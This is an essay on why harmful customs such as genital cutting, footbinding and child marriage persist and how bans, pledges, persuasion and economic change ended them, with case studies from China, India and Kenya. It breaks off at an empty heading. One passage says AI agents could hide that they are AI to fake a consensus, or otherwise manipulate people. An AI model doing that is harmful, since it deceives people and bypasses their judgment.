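# What campaigns to end entrenched harmful customs imply for AI systems that shift social norms

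## Why people keep customs they dislike, and how AI can affect them

Female genital cutting means removing or injuring female genital tissue for non-medical reasons. Many laws and United Nations bodies call it female genital mutilation, or FGM. It has no known health benefits, and it can cause severe bleeding, infection, infertility and death in childbirth. Footbinding, in which Chinese families wrapped girls' feet tightly to keep them small, lasted about a thousand years. Child marriage, which usually means marriage before 18, is still common in parts of Africa and South Asia. Most parents who follow these customs want the best for their daughters, and some privately wish they could stop.

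Reformers have tried to end all three customs. Governments have banned them, charities have paid families or argued with them, and villages have publicly given up a practice together. Some of these efforts worked and others did not, and researchers still disagree about why. The question now matters for AI too, because AI systems can change what people think their neighbours do and want by advising people one at a time, posing as crowds or guiding group discussions.

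### Two kinds of belief

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they think others follow it and expect them to do the same. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a stricter definition in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). It requires that a person know the rule and prefer to follow it on condition that she believes both that enough people follow it and that enough people think she should. Some people will then comply, but others do so only if they also think they might suffer for breaking the rule, for example through gossip or shunning.

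The condition separates a norm from a habit. Most people would keep brushing their teeth whatever their neighbours did. But in Bicchieri's other example, an employee won't ask for pay based on her education if she expects her co-workers to use seniority instead.

This definition does not include the person's own opinion of the rule. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but wear one anyway, because each thinks the people around her regard it as a duty. A rule can therefore persist after people stop supporting it. Harm alone does not end a rule either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of corruption, which can bring a society to the brink of collapse and still persist.

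A convention is a practice that each person prefers to keep as long as enough others do, even if everyone would be better off with a different one. *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices* (Mackie and LeJeune, 2009), a paper for UNICEF, uses Swedish traffic as an example. Swedes drove on the left while continental Europe drove on the right, and accidents increased as more people crossed the border. No driver could fix this alone, so the whole country switched on the same day and hour.

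People follow a convention because it serves their own interests, but they may follow a social norm that otherwise goes against their interests to win approval or avoid disapproval. Female genital cutting can be a convention, a social norm, or both. Where men will not marry uncut women, it is a convention of the marriage market. But Mackie and LeJeune also cite fieldwork in The Gambia, where people said little about marriage and children taunted uncut girls until their mothers relented.

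### Private value, material payoff and what others do

The economists La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries*, sort the evidence on changing norms with a simple formula. The value of an action *a* to a person is

u_a = f(v_a, y_a, p_a)

Here v_a is the private value she places on the action whatever anyone else does, y_a is the material payoff, such as a wage or a fine, and p_a is the share of people who choose the same action. The total rises with the first two terms, and with the third if people want to conform. A custom can last because of any of these three terms, or because people are wrong about one another's private values. A remedy for one of these four causes may do nothing about another.

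The simplest reason people keep a harmful custom is that they personally believe in it. *Forbidden, yet common*, a study of the Oromo in central Ethiopia, describes a father who opposed genital cutting and a mother who thought that leaving her daughters uncut would disgrace them. She arranged the cutting in secret, and he found out when he came home from the fields and saw the girls receiving treatment. Changing such beliefs requires persuasion, through information or arguments that change what people think of the practice itself.

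Persuasion has had some success. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott report a trial in Sierra Leone, where cutting marks a girl's entry into a women's secret society. In some communities people discussed the harms of cutting, and in others they chose a different sign to replace it in the ceremony. Three years later, both approaches had lowered a girl's chance of being cut by 7 to 8 percentage points, or about 23%. In Egypt, a government radio campaign about the health effects of cutting made women who grew up within its range 13% less likely to be cut.

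The Egyptian women also brought their families a bride price (the payment from the groom's side) about 25% lower, so families who gave up cutting lost money. The obvious response is to pay families, in cash or goods, to drop or delay a practice. In one experiment, Save the Children offered parents such payments if their daughter did not marry before 18, and girls eligible for two years of payments were 19 percentage points less likely to marry by that age.

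Early marriage had signaled that a bride was traditional and therefore desirable, and the money seems to have worked by giving families another explanation for waiting. But payments can also weaken people's existing motives. When researchers in Afghanistan offered teachers a reward for reporting absent colleagues, reporting fell, because many people who saw unpaid reporting as a duty found paid reporting repugnant.

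### A marriage market in numbers

The need to match others is harder to see from the outside. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015) illustrate it with a simple game in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*. Each family has sons and daughters. It either cuts its daughters and wants cut wives for its sons, or does neither. The game pairs families at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both families have the same practice.

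Suppose a successful match is worth b = 10 to each family and cutting does harm c = 2, which covers the girl's pain and the risk to her health. If two families meet and both cut, each gets 8. If neither cuts, each gets 10. If only one cuts, there is no marriage, so the family that cuts gets −2 and the other gets 0. When a share *p* of all families cut, a family can expect 10p − 2 from cutting and 10(1 − p) from not cutting.

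| Share of families that cut | Expected payoff from cutting | Expected payoff from not cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 0 |
| 80% | 6 | 2 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 0% | −2 | 10 |

Cutting pays better when more than 60% of families cut. In general the dividing line is (b + c)/(2b).

Suppose every family cuts. A family's benefit falls from 8 to 0 if it stops alone, so nobody stops, even though every family would get 10 if they all did. If 30% stop together, cutting is still worth 5 and stopping only 3, so the families that stopped have reason to go back. If 45% stop, cutting is worth 3.5 and stopping 4.5, so the remaining families do better by joining them. The tipping point is the share of people abandoning a practice beyond which the rest follow without further pressure, and in this example it is just over 40%.

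The remedy is therefore to get enough families to abandon the practice at the same time. Campaigners usually finish with a public declaration, in which families or villages announce together that they are giving it up, so that everyone else can see that marriage prospects have changed. Mackie and LeJeune add that a declaration will not last if outsiders impose it or if it comes before real discussion.

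How large a group has to move depends heavily on the values assumed. If families come to believe that cutting does them 6 units of harm instead of 2, the dividing line rises to 80%, and just over 20% need to stop. So persuasion can make joint abandonment easier even where it changes nobody's behaviour by itself. Mackie and LeJeune describe the same effect in words.

A different assumption instead raises the share of families who must stop cutting before the rest will follow. Mackie and LeJeune suppose that cutting still helps a girl to marry when other families have stopped. They rank that outcome second best of four for her family, whereas Efferson and colleagues rank it worst. If it has any value between 8 and 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, more than 80% of families must stop before the rest will follow, so a campaign that aimed for 40% would fail.

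Laboratory experiments by Damon Centola and colleagues give yet another figure. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) summarises their finding that a minority of around 25% that held to its own convention got the whole group to adopt it. It would be rash to apply that figure to a choice about a daughter's body and marriage.

The game also treats all families alike. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model starts from how many others must act before an individual does. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) counts this model among the foundations of the field. For a harmful custom, the threshold is the share of others who must give it up before a particular person or family will. If thresholds vary enough, a community may have no tipping point.

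The marriage game is therefore a hypothesis about cutting, though a very influential one. Mackie first developed it by comparing cutting with footbinding. It predicts that within a group of intermarrying families, nearly all cut or almost none do, and that once a large enough minority has publicly stopped, the others will stop without further pressure. Evidence from Senegal, Sudan and Somalia tests these predictions.

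### When people misread each other

In the marriage game, each family correctly believes that the others cut. In pluralistic ignorance, by contrast, most people privately reject a norm but wrongly believe that most others support it. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport and describes an early survey by his student Daniel Katz. Most white members of American college fraternities told Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they kept voting to exclude them because each thought that most other members objected.

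People can misjudge how much support a custom has because those who dislike it stay silent. They can also be misled by what *Modelling social norms* calls false enforcement, in which people punish others for breaking a rule that they themselves dislike. But the misperception can arise without either. In the mathematical model in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026), it arises simply because private attitudes change faster than beliefs about other people's attitudes, and it lasts longest in "tight" cultures, where norms are strict and dissenters are punished.

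Here the remedy is to correct false beliefs by finding out what people really think and telling them. This is often done through a nudge, which steers behaviour by changing how choices or information are presented, without forbidding options or changing prices much. The remedy is cheap and quick, which explains much of its appeal, but it depends on two conditions. First, people must be wrong about each other's views, since accurate news that most neighbours support a custom would presumably strengthen it. Second, their choices must depend on what others do or think. *Norm nudging* points out that such information otherwise has little effect.

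Even when people do misjudge what others think, correcting them may change little. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025) reports experiments in which telling people the true level of public agreement was largely ineffective, though it made them slightly more willing to voice an opinion. Gavrilets and colleagues suggest that in tight cultures it may help more to make speaking up safer, through anonymity or legal protection.

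### Bans and mixed motives

In the formula, a ban lowers the material payoff of a practice by attaching a penalty to it, but only if somebody enforces the ban. Enforcement often depends on neighbours who are willing to report each other. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott cite a study of 17 low- and middle-income countries that raised the legal age of marriage between 1995 and 2012. Child marriage fell, mainly in the cities, where the old norm had less support. A law might also lead people to conclude that public opinion has changed, though the two economists know of no causal evidence for this from developing countries.

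Where support for a custom is strong, people may continue it in secret after a ban. *Targeting a future generation free from female genital mutilation* reports that, according to informants in central Tanzania, families no longer hold cutting ceremonies and practitioners now cut babies in secret to evade the law. This is a serious failure of enforcement, but it differs from backlash, which is an increase in a practice, or in attachment to it, caused by an attempt to suppress it. People who say that bans backfire often confuse the two.

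In most places several of the four reasons operate at once. A Somali mother quoted in *I just wanted to be like everyone else…* called cutting "a compulsory thing in our hearts" and added that uncut daughters would be an embarrassment, which expresses both conviction and social pressure. Mackie and LeJeune compare the situation to a firing squad of two, in which either bullet would kill, so removing one soldier would not save the victim. A campaign can correctly identify one reason, deal with it well, and still see no change because another reason is enough to keep the custom going.

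### Where AI systems come in

AI systems can act on norms in three ways. An assistant can advise individuals, which mainly affects their private convictions, though its answers may also change what they believe about everyone else. AI agents, programs that can post and reply online on their own, can appear as many voices. If they hide that they are AI, they can create a simulated consensus, a false impression that many people hold a view. An AI mediator can help a group learn what its members think and agree on a change, much as human facilitators do before a public declaration. Human campaigns give some reason to take all three seriously. Mackie and LeJeune observe that people judge an adviser by good will and competence, that many peers persuade better than a few, and that community discussion changes attitudes. Gavrilets and colleagues already list algorithms that amplify some opinions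 and suppress others among the causes of pluralistic ignorance. Any of the three can also be used for manipulation, which is influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgment.

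## Footbinding in China: failed edicts, pledge societies and changing work

Mackie's marriage-market argument began with footbinding, which Chinese families gave up within a few decades. A woman of the family, usually the mother, started binding a girl's feet when the girl was about five to eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the sole and kept the foot tightly wrapped. In the most severe form, the arch eventually broke, leaving the foot about ten centimetres long, and the woman could hardly walk without the bindings. A milder form did not break the arch, so a girl could later take the cloth off and, after a painful period, walk much as other people did.

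Footbinding probably started among palace dancers around the tenth century and spread to ordinary families. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, cites a figure of 50 to 80% of women with bound feet in 1835, depending on the place. Bossen and Gates (2017), in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, estimate that nearly 200 million women had bound feet in the nineteenth century, though they admit to a good deal of guesswork. By 1950 few families were still binding their daughters' feet. Researchers disagree about how much campaigners, governments and cheap factory cloth each contributed to the decline.

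### The Manchu ban that never took effect

The Manchus, a northeastern people whose women did not bind their feet, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled China as the Qing dynasty until the revolution of 1911. Mackie writes that they tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 and failed entirely, despite intimidating penalties. Other historians argue that the ban backfired because the Han Chinese majority took up binding as a sign of resistance.

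The anthropologist John Shepherd checked the documents and found no such ban. Manchu rulers did prohibit binding in 1636 and 1638, but only for the people they then controlled in the northeast, where the order seems to have worked (Shepherd 2018, *Footbinding as Fashion*). In 1645 they forced Chinese men to shave their heads and wear the queue, and crushed the rebellions that followed, but none of those orders mentions women's feet. A draft edict of 1664 would have forbidden binding for girls born from 1662 onwards, but it set no penalty, and Shepherd (2016), in *The Qing, the Manchus, and Footbinding*, concludes that the court withdrew it before anyone could carry it out.

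So Han families had no ban to resist in the 1660s, and the episode is neither an early example of backlash nor evidence that bans fail. Better examples of failure come from the nineteenth century. Mackie reports that an edict of 1847 achieved nothing and that decades of criticism by liberal scholars had no apparent effect.

### The pledge societies

In 1874 missionaries founded the first society against footbinding, for their Chinese converts. They borrowed its method from American temperance campaigners, who asked people to sign a pledge not to drink. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet.

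Western women in Shanghai organised the Natural Foot Society in 1895 to reach the non-Christian elite. Chinese reformers set up their own Anti-Footbinding Society there in 1897, and it eventually had 300,000 members. By 1908, according to Mackie, leading Chinese opinion had turned against the custom, and a committee of Chinese women took over the Natural Foot Society.

In 1898 the reformers Kang Youwei and Liang Qichao persuaded the emperor to ban footbinding, arguing that it shamed China before the West and wasted women's labour. The court soon rescinded the ban, but issued another in 1902, after foreign armies had put down the antiforeign Boxer Rebellion. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) dates the renewed ban to 1905 instead. The new republic banned the custom again in 1912, and several warlords later sent soldiers or inspectors to enforce their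 own bans.

### Why two promises work better than one

In the coordination game, a family that stops binding alone ruins its daughter's chances of marriage. Suppose that 20 families in a district of 1,000, each with one son and one daughter, promise only to stop binding. Their 20 daughters then enter a marriage market where no family has agreed to accept them. If the families also promise that their sons will marry only women with natural feet, there are 20 young men who must look for wives like these daughters. As long as the families can find one another, every daughter has possible husbands, and the remaining disadvantage is a narrower choice of partners.

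The simplest form of the game pairs families at random, so if only 20 families in 1,000 stopped footbinding, they would do very badly. A pledge society helps them by making the pairing less random. Mackie therefore distinguishes two numbers. The first, *k*, is the smallest group whose members are better off giving up the practice together, even with fewer partners to choose from. The second, *t*, is the tipping point for the whole marriage market. In his diagram *k* is smaller than *t*, so a group can survive long before it is large enough to convert everyone else.

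Once a pledge society reaches *k* members, they have no reason to go back to footbinding, and they have a reason to recruit, because each new family widens the choice of marriage partners for existing members. Below *k*, a family might be tempted to break its pledge, so it mattered that people pledged publicly, at first within church congregations, where breaking their word would have damaged the family's honour.

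Education about the harm of binding lowers both *k* and *t*, as persuasion does in the marriage game. If *t* falls below the number of families who have already pledged, the rest follow. Behaviour may not change before then, so Mackie advises reformers to judge an education campaign by whether attitudes change.

News from abroad countered what Mackie calls a belief trap, a belief that is too risky to test. A mother who thinks that no one will marry a girl with natural feet can't risk finding out with her own daughter. The societies told people that no other country bound women's feet and that the practice was making China lose face. Mackie judges that outside opinion helped the Chinese campaigners more than it hurt them, although foreign condemnation could easily have provoked a defensive reaction and some Western reformers were obtusely hostile to Chinese culture. He wrote the paper to recommend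 the same kind of pledge against genital cutting in Africa, where villages in Senegal later made public declarations against it.

He also considers whether modernisation would have ended footbinding anyway. One objection is that family life changed slowly, while footbinding in the cities collapsed early. In one sample, parents arranged 54% of urban marriages between 1900 and 1938, and still arranged 31% in the late 1940s. Another objection is that economic growth alone should have spread the custom if, as a missionary reported in 1865, only poverty kept it from becoming universal. This is a good reply to a vague theory of modernisation, but it does not answer the more specific claim that factories destroyed the value of the work that girls with bound feet did at home.

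### How to read the Tinghsien figures

The best-known figures on the decline of footbinding come from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing that the sociologist Sidney Gamble studied. Mackie reports that footbinding there fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919.

The figures make sense if the years are years of birth, so that 94% describes girls born around 1899 and zero describes girls born after 1919. They cannot describe all women living in those years, because most women whose feet were bound in 1899 were still alive in 1919, and a broken arch does not heal. Adding the age at which binding began gives the dates when families changed their minds. At six to eight years old, the 1899 girls had their feet bound in about 1905 to 1907, and the first girls to escape binding entirely reached that age in about 1925 to 1927.

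This places the collapse later. Ten years after Western women founded the Natural Foot Society, nearly all families in Tinghsien were still binding their daughters' feet. They stopped over the next two decades. During that time, the republic banned footbinding and machine-made thread increasingly competed with homespun. The decline was fast, but its speed alone doesn't show whether enough families had pledged to accept brides with unbound feet or the price of homespun thread had suddenly fallen, since either could cause a fast decline.

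The rest of rural China did not follow Tinghsien's timetable either. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (Brown, Bossen, Gates and colleagues, 2012) draws on interviews with elderly women in many provinces. In most of the northern counties studied, more than 65% of girls born between 1925 and 1929 had their feet bound at some time, so parents were still starting to bind their daughters' feet about 20 years after the national ban. In Luliang, in the southwestern province of Yunnan, the rate stayed above 80% even for girls born in the early 1940s. In three Sichuan counties, the rate rose for girls born between 1910 and 1914.

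These figures count anyone who ever had bound feet, even briefly. In Sichuan, the north and the southwest, about 70% of the women who married before 1950 had had their feet bound at some point, but only about 35% of that group still had bound feet when they married. A cohort can therefore look almost unchanged even though many of its families had started binding and then stopped.

### Girls' work

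The anthropologists Bossen and Gates began by asking what work village women with bound feet did, a question earlier writers had mostly ignored. One woman they interviewed, from Shaanxi in the north, was seven when her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field, made her walk home and then sat her down to spin. She also spun for other households, for money or steamed bread. She remembered her mother saying that nobody would want a girl with big feet, so her account fits both the work and the marriage explanations for footbinding.

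Bossen and Gates argue that footbinding was an effective way to make a young girl sit still and work with her hands. Mothers continued the practice while that work brought in income and stopped when factory thread and cloth undercut handmade goods. In the villages they studied, the odds of having bound feet were about 2.1 times as high for girls who did handwork for income as for girls who did not. That comparison does not adjust for family wealth or education.

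Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips did make such adjustments, using largely the same interviews, with 4,973 women in ten Sichuan counties and 2,710 women in 11 other inland provinces. Their models adjust for county, birth year, parents' education, farm work and whether the family owned land, a house or a draft animal. Outside Sichuan, they also adjust for whether the mother had bound feet. The odds below are converted from their coefficients.

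| Characteristic of the girl | Odds of bound feet, 11 provinces | Odds of bound feet, Sichuan |
|---|---|---|
| Did handwork for sale, wages or exchange | 1.6 times as high | 1.6 times as high |
| One more point on a four-point wealth scale | 1.4 times as high | 1.2 times as high |
| Born one year later | 0.76 times as high | 0.84 times as high |
| Mother had bound feet | 6.2 times as high | not recorded |

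Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips express the handwork result differently, reporting that girls who did handwork were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet in the 11 provinces and 1.05 times as likely in Sichuan. Much of the gap between the Sichuan figure and Bossen and Gates's 2.1 comes from this difference in measure. If nearly nine girls in ten have bound feet anyway, multiplying the odds by 1.6 can raise the share only slightly.

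The association between paid handwork and footbinding is modest. Outside Sichuan, being born two years later lowered a girl's odds of being bound by about as much as paid handwork raised them, and whether her mother had bound feet mattered far more. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data to test this result, the association with handwork narrowly lost statistical significance in the 11 provinces but remained significant in Sichuan. They suspect that pooling the provinces obscures regional differences, since commercial spinning mattered in the north and making mats and baskets mattered in the southwest.

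Among the 137 women with complete records, those with bound feet did not spin more cotton in a day than the others, except perhaps in one county. This finding is more awkward for the theory, because they should have spun more if binding kept girls at the wheel. They didn't spin less either, which refutes the old idea that bound feet made women an economic burden.

The surveys also compare girls who did different work, but the claim about the end of footbinding concerns what happened when the work disappeared. To support this claim, Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips rely on trade history and recollection. Railways, roads and dredged rivers brought factory goods to country markets at different dates, which would explain why footbinding declined unevenly. Some women remembered when raw cotton sold for more than the thread they could spin from it. This evidence is plausible, but nobody has yet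 matched the arrival of cheap thread, county by county, with the year binding stopped.

Other economists assume that binding always reduced the work a family got from its daughter, whereas Bossen and Gates argue that it secured her labour. The 2023 version of *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* traces the spread of footbinding to the imperial examinations, which from the Song dynasty (960 to 1276) let talented men rise in society and so raised the stakes of marriage. An extract in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Foot Binding* (2019) attributes the decline partly to the end of those examinations in 1905 and to girls' widening opportunities, and partly to modern industry, which made restricted movement a greater economic disadvantage. This account and Bossen and Gates's both predict that industry would end the custom, so its end can't show which is right.

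### What girls knew of the ban

Two-thirds of the women who were asked had heard, as girls, that the government prohibited footbinding. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips reasoned that if bans had saved girls from binding, those girls would be especially likely to remember the bans. But knowing of a ban did not predict who had bound feet, and the result was nowhere near statistical significance (*p* = 0.957).

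This is weaker evidence against bans than it seems. Parents decided whether to bind, and by 2006 nobody could ask them what they had known. The model also controls for county and birth year, so if a ban discouraged everyone in a district at once, those terms would absorb most of its effect. The result does count against the idea that news of the law influenced individual families within a district.

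The women's own accounts show that many evaded the bans, but they show no sign of backlash. Many women took off their bindings when an inspector was due or when the family faced a fine, then put them back on. Across the provinces, women who had heard of a prohibition were somewhat more likely to report unbinding, but the link disappeared in two Yunnan counties where the researchers were confident that unbinding had been permanent.

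### Marriage, ridicule and status

Among the women whom Brown, Bossen and colleagues studied, 99% had married, but only 66% of those who married by 1949 had ever had bound feet, which suggests that footbinding was not necessary for marriage. This comparison is a little unfair to Mackie, because some of the women with natural feet grew up after the custom had begun to fade. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on age groups in which most girls had bound feet, and asked whether binding helped a woman marry into a wealthier household. In most regions it made no significant difference. Melissa Brown told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that the correlation appeared in only two of 28 counties, although women believed that binding brought a better marriage.

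A false belief can sustain a custom as well as a true one if people are afraid to test it. This makes the belief trap more important to Mackie's argument than he perhaps intended, and the marriage market less important. Showing families that girls with natural feet were already marrying well might also be an easier remedy than a pledge.

Shepherd thinks families feared ridicule. In his account, binding was an arbitrary fashion that spread from local elites, and parents kept it up because a girl with natural feet lost standing and was mocked. The interviews partly support him. When researchers asked why people bound feet, women most often said it was tradition or everybody did it, and 35.7% mentioned marriage. Mackerras (2020), reviewing *Footbinding as Fashion*, notes how often women from different regions and periods spoke of wanting respect and fearing mockery.

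Shepherd's objection to the labour theories rests mainly on Taiwan, where the Japanese colonial government recorded footbinding in the censuses of 1905 and 1915. Dry-field farming is easier on bound feet than work in flooded rice fields, yet Cheung (2019), in *Bound for better things?*, reports that districts with dry-field farming did not have higher rates of binding. Ko (2020), in a review of *Footbinding as Fashion*, replies that the handwork explanation may fail in Taiwan and still hold in Sichuan and Yunnan. Ko's point seems right, and Shepherd's book concentrates on the custom's heyday rather than its decline. A theory of fashion explains why families copied those of higher status, but to explain why footbinding ended, it also needs a reason for the higher-status families to stop. The campaigns among the urban elite are an obvious candidate.

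### Cities and villages

It is reasonable to give the pledge societies some of the credit for the decline of footbinding in the coastal cities. People there seem to have stopped binding in the first two decades of the twentieth century, soon after the campaigns began and among the classes the campaigns targeted. But textile mills were opening there in the same years, and Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips point out that no quantitative survey exists to separate the effect of the mills from that of the campaigns. Nobody has compared members of the societies with similar neighbours who did not join.

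The well-known figure of 300,000 members was about one in 1,500 of China's roughly 450 million people in 1900. That is far below a national tipping point under any version of the game. Because marriage markets are local, the membership could still have mattered if members lived close together and married into one another's families, but the total doesn't show whether they did.

The evidence that pledges ended footbinding in the villages is weak. Before Mackie's paper appeared, Gates told him that the rural women she had interviewed almost never recalled a direct campaign against footbinding. He answered that the societies might have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of the elite. He may be right, but that would mean villagers abandoned the custom without exchanging the pledges that his theory treats as the decisive innovation.

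The rural figures also fit poorly with the marriage game's all-or-nothing prediction, since many Sichuan counties spent years at intermediate rates of footbinding. This could partly reflect averaging villages that had stopped with villages that had not. It could equally mean that each family considered its own daughter's work, health and protests. In Sichuan, 44% of the women whose feet had been bound said they resisted, and some parents gave in.

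Economic change and coordination could also have worked together. Once a girl's spinning earned nothing, binding was worth less to her family. In Mackie's diagram, that lowers both the size of a workable group and the tipping point, as education does. A campaign that began after factory thread arrived would therefore have needed fewer converts than one that began before. This is probably the best reading of the case, but it is inferred from the two theories, and no study has tested it directly.

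Bans had the clearest effect where a government could enforce them within households. In Taiwan, the Japanese intensified their campaign in the 1910s and outlawed binding in 1915. Cheung credits them with ending the practice, although a local Natural Feet Association had been active in Taipei since 1900. The Chinese republic could send inspectors to villages but couldn't keep them there. Parents in some Yunnan villages began binding their daughters' feet as late as the 1950s, and Brown, Bossen and colleagues date the final end of the practice to the Communist government's drive later that decade to move women out of the home and into collective work.

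## Child marriage in India and cutting in Kenya: two colonial-era bans that were defied

Chinese parents often evaded the bans on footbinding, but nothing suggests that the bans led them to bind more girls. Two bans under British rule more plausibly backfired. In India, parents hurried to marry off young daughters before a minimum marriage age took effect in 1930. In the Meru district of Kenya, girls responded to a 1956 ban on genital cutting by cutting one another with razor blades. These reactions had different causes, and child marriage in India later fell.

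### Six months' notice

The Child Marriage Restraint Act of 1929 set a minimum age of 14 for brides and 18 for grooms. It is often called the Sarda Act, after Har Bilas Sarda, the Indian legislator who introduced it. Adults who arranged an underage marriage risked a month in prison and a fine of up to 1,000 rupees, but the marriage itself remained valid. The Act applied in British India, the provinces that Britain governed directly, but not in the princely states, whose Indian rulers kept their own laws.

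The Act became law on 28 September 1929 and took effect on 1 April 1930. Suppose a couple had a nine-year-old daughter that autumn and planned to marry her at 12. They would commit an offence if they held the wedding in 1932 as planned, but not if they held it by March 1930. A family that already meant to wait until 14 had no reason to change its plans.

Census officials thought many families had reasoned this way. Their report on the 1931 census blamed the six-month gap for most of the "enormous increase" in marriages of children under ten. Marriage registers, which Muslims and Christians commonly kept, also showed a sharp rise in marriages in the months before April. Roy and Tam (2025), in *Impact of British Colonial Gender Reform on Early Female Marriages*, add anecdotal reports that some high-caste families accepted lower-caste or disabled grooms, presumably because they had no time to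 look further.

These families may have overestimated the danger. Enforcement depended mostly on private citizens and reform associations to report offences, and officials had recorded only 33 prosecutions by February 1931. A few weeks before the Act took effect, the minister for India admitted in the British Parliament that only public opinion could make it work (Hansard, 1930).

### What the 1931 census can show

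In May 1933 Eleanor Rathbone, a member of Parliament, read out the census figures for the province of Bihar and Orissa (Hansard, 1933). The number of wives and widows aged one to ten had risen 85%, from 504,920 in 1921 to 934,391 in 1931. Among babies under one, it had risen from 507 to 4,959.

These counts can't establish that the Act was responsible. The population had changed over the decade, and other things might have too. The census also recorded who was married but not when they had married, so a nine-year-old wife could have married at any time since 1922.

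Roy and Tam dealt with part of this problem by comparing British India with the princely states, where marriage rates had followed a similar path between 1911 and 1921. In those years, about 104 of every 1,000 girls aged five to ten in British India were or had been married. By 1931 the rate had risen by 18 to 25% relative to the princely states. For girls aged 10 to 15, the increase was about 6%, and it was not statistically significant after allowing for regional trends. This pattern fits a rush to marry before a deadline, because more than 40% of the older girls would have been married anyway, which left fewer weddings to bring forward.

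The comparison gives too low an estimate if families also rushed to marry off their children in Baroda, a princely state that tightened its own marriage law in 1930. But the estimate is far smaller than the 85% that Rathbone quoted, so either Bihar and Orissa was exceptional or much of the rise had causes that also affected the princely states.

The 1931 census also can't show whether more girls were marrying or the same girls were marrying sooner. Nearly all Indian women married eventually, so a girl who married at 8 instead of 12 raised the count in 1931 but not the count a few years later. Losing four years of childhood was a serious harm to her, but it didn't mean that anyone new had taken up the custom.

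Using later censuses, Roy and Tam estimate that the Act reduced the marriage rate of girls aged 10 to 15 by 51% during 1961 to 1981, again relative to the princely states. It is hard to be sure that the Act caused this difference, because after independence the same minimum age came to apply throughout India. By then the two areas differed only in how early they had adopted it and in everything else that separated British from princely rule.

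Roy and Tam suspect that the Act helped to change norms, which parents then passed on to their children. They note that urban districts in British India complied better than urban districts elsewhere and had no rush, although colonial officials were concentrated there. They acknowledge that they can't identify the mechanism, but the figures rule out a lasting increase. The Act would have looked like a disaster in 1931 but probably like a success by 1981.

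### The missions and the Kikuyu

Among the Kikuyu of central Kenya and the neighbouring Meru, cutting was part of the initiation that made a girl a woman. In the 1920s Protestant missionaries pressed the colonial government to restrict it. Officials encouraged local councils of African men to require the girl's consent, register the women who did the cutting and limit how much tissue they removed. Drawing on archives and interviews, Thomas (1996) reports in *Ngaitana (I will circumcise myself)* that most people ignored these rules.

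Open conflict began in 1929. Some missions made renouncing cutting a test of Christian loyalty, while the Kikuyu Central Association, a political organisation, defended the custom. When the Methodist church in Meru introduced a loyalty declaration early in 1930, its membership fell from 70 to 6 within weeks. Young people performed a dance-song called Muthirigu, in which they accused missionaries, officials and African elders by name of corrupting custom, seducing young women and stealing land. The government banned the song but was unwilling to ban cutting across the colony. According to Face2Face Africa, a news site, the dispute also led the Kikuyu to open independent churches and schools that tolerated the custom.

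Missionaries in China had also asked converts for a pledge, but members there promised one another husbands for their daughters. The Methodists seem to have demanded loyalty in their declaration without offering families anything comparable. This episode fits well with Mackie and LeJeune's warning about declarations imposed by outsiders.

The controversy is good evidence that pressure from outsiders can turn a custom into a political cause, but not that more girls underwent cutting. Sixty-four Methodists left their church, but nobody counted how many of their daughters were cut.

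### The Meru ban of 1956

The next attempt came during the Mau Mau rebellion, an armed uprising against British rule. In March 1956 J. A. Cumber, the senior British official in Meru, told the district council that the Meru could show their gratitude for a recent land settlement by accepting a coffee tax and banning cutting. The settlement had separated them from the Kikuyu. In April the Njuri Ncheke, a council of male elders that the British had made part of local government, voted unanimously for the ban.

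The vote probably overstates how much the elders supported the ban. A former headman told Thomas that nobody could argue with the authorities during the emergency. Local people told Gerald Casey, a white settler who looked into the ban, that the elders attributed it to the government and Cumber attributed it to the elders. Martha Kanini, the only woman on the district council, remembered Cumber telling her to keep quiet while the men discussed the ban.

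One chief recalled that by the time he got home from the elders' meeting, all the girls in his area had already been cut. In another place, girls bought razor blades and went into the bush while their parents listened to the headman announce the ban. The movement spread through the district in waves until 1959. Older people mockingly called the girls Ngaitana, "I will circumcise myself", which was also what many girls told the authorities in order to protect the people who had helped them.

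Over three years, prosecutors charged more than 2,400 people in the African Courts, which handled cases under local law. Thomas estimates from the court registers that fathers made up 43% of them, the girls 33%, mothers 20% and the women who did the cutting 3%. Fines ranged from 50 to 400 shillings. Casey's shepherd, who earned 50 shillings a month, was fined the maximum, which was later reduced to 50 shillings on appeal.

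Thomas's interviews suggest that thousands more people paid fines in livestock to headmen and local elders, who ate the animals. The government's African militia burned down the homes of one early group, and many girls did weeks of manual labour such as digging roads. Nobody enforced the ban in remote Tharaka. In July 1957 the official who oversaw the African Courts complained that "the avalanche does not slow up". Casey wrote to the British member of Parliament Barbara Castle, who raised the matter in the House of Commons, and the colonial government shifted from prosecution to education. Cases ended by March 1959. Thomas thinks nearly all adolescent girls had undergone cutting by then.

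The number of prosecutions reflects how much defiance the authorities pursued, not how much the ban increased cutting. Apart from a few dozen girls from strongly Christian families, every girl in Meru had expected to be cut anyway. Many of Thomas's interviewees believed that the ban encouraged cutting, and a former headman said it drew in girls whom the spread of Christianity would have spared. These are memories from almost forty years later, and no count exists to check them against. The evidence that girls were cut at younger ages is firmer. The first groups were about 13 or 14, but some later groups were eight or younger.

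### What the girls stood to lose

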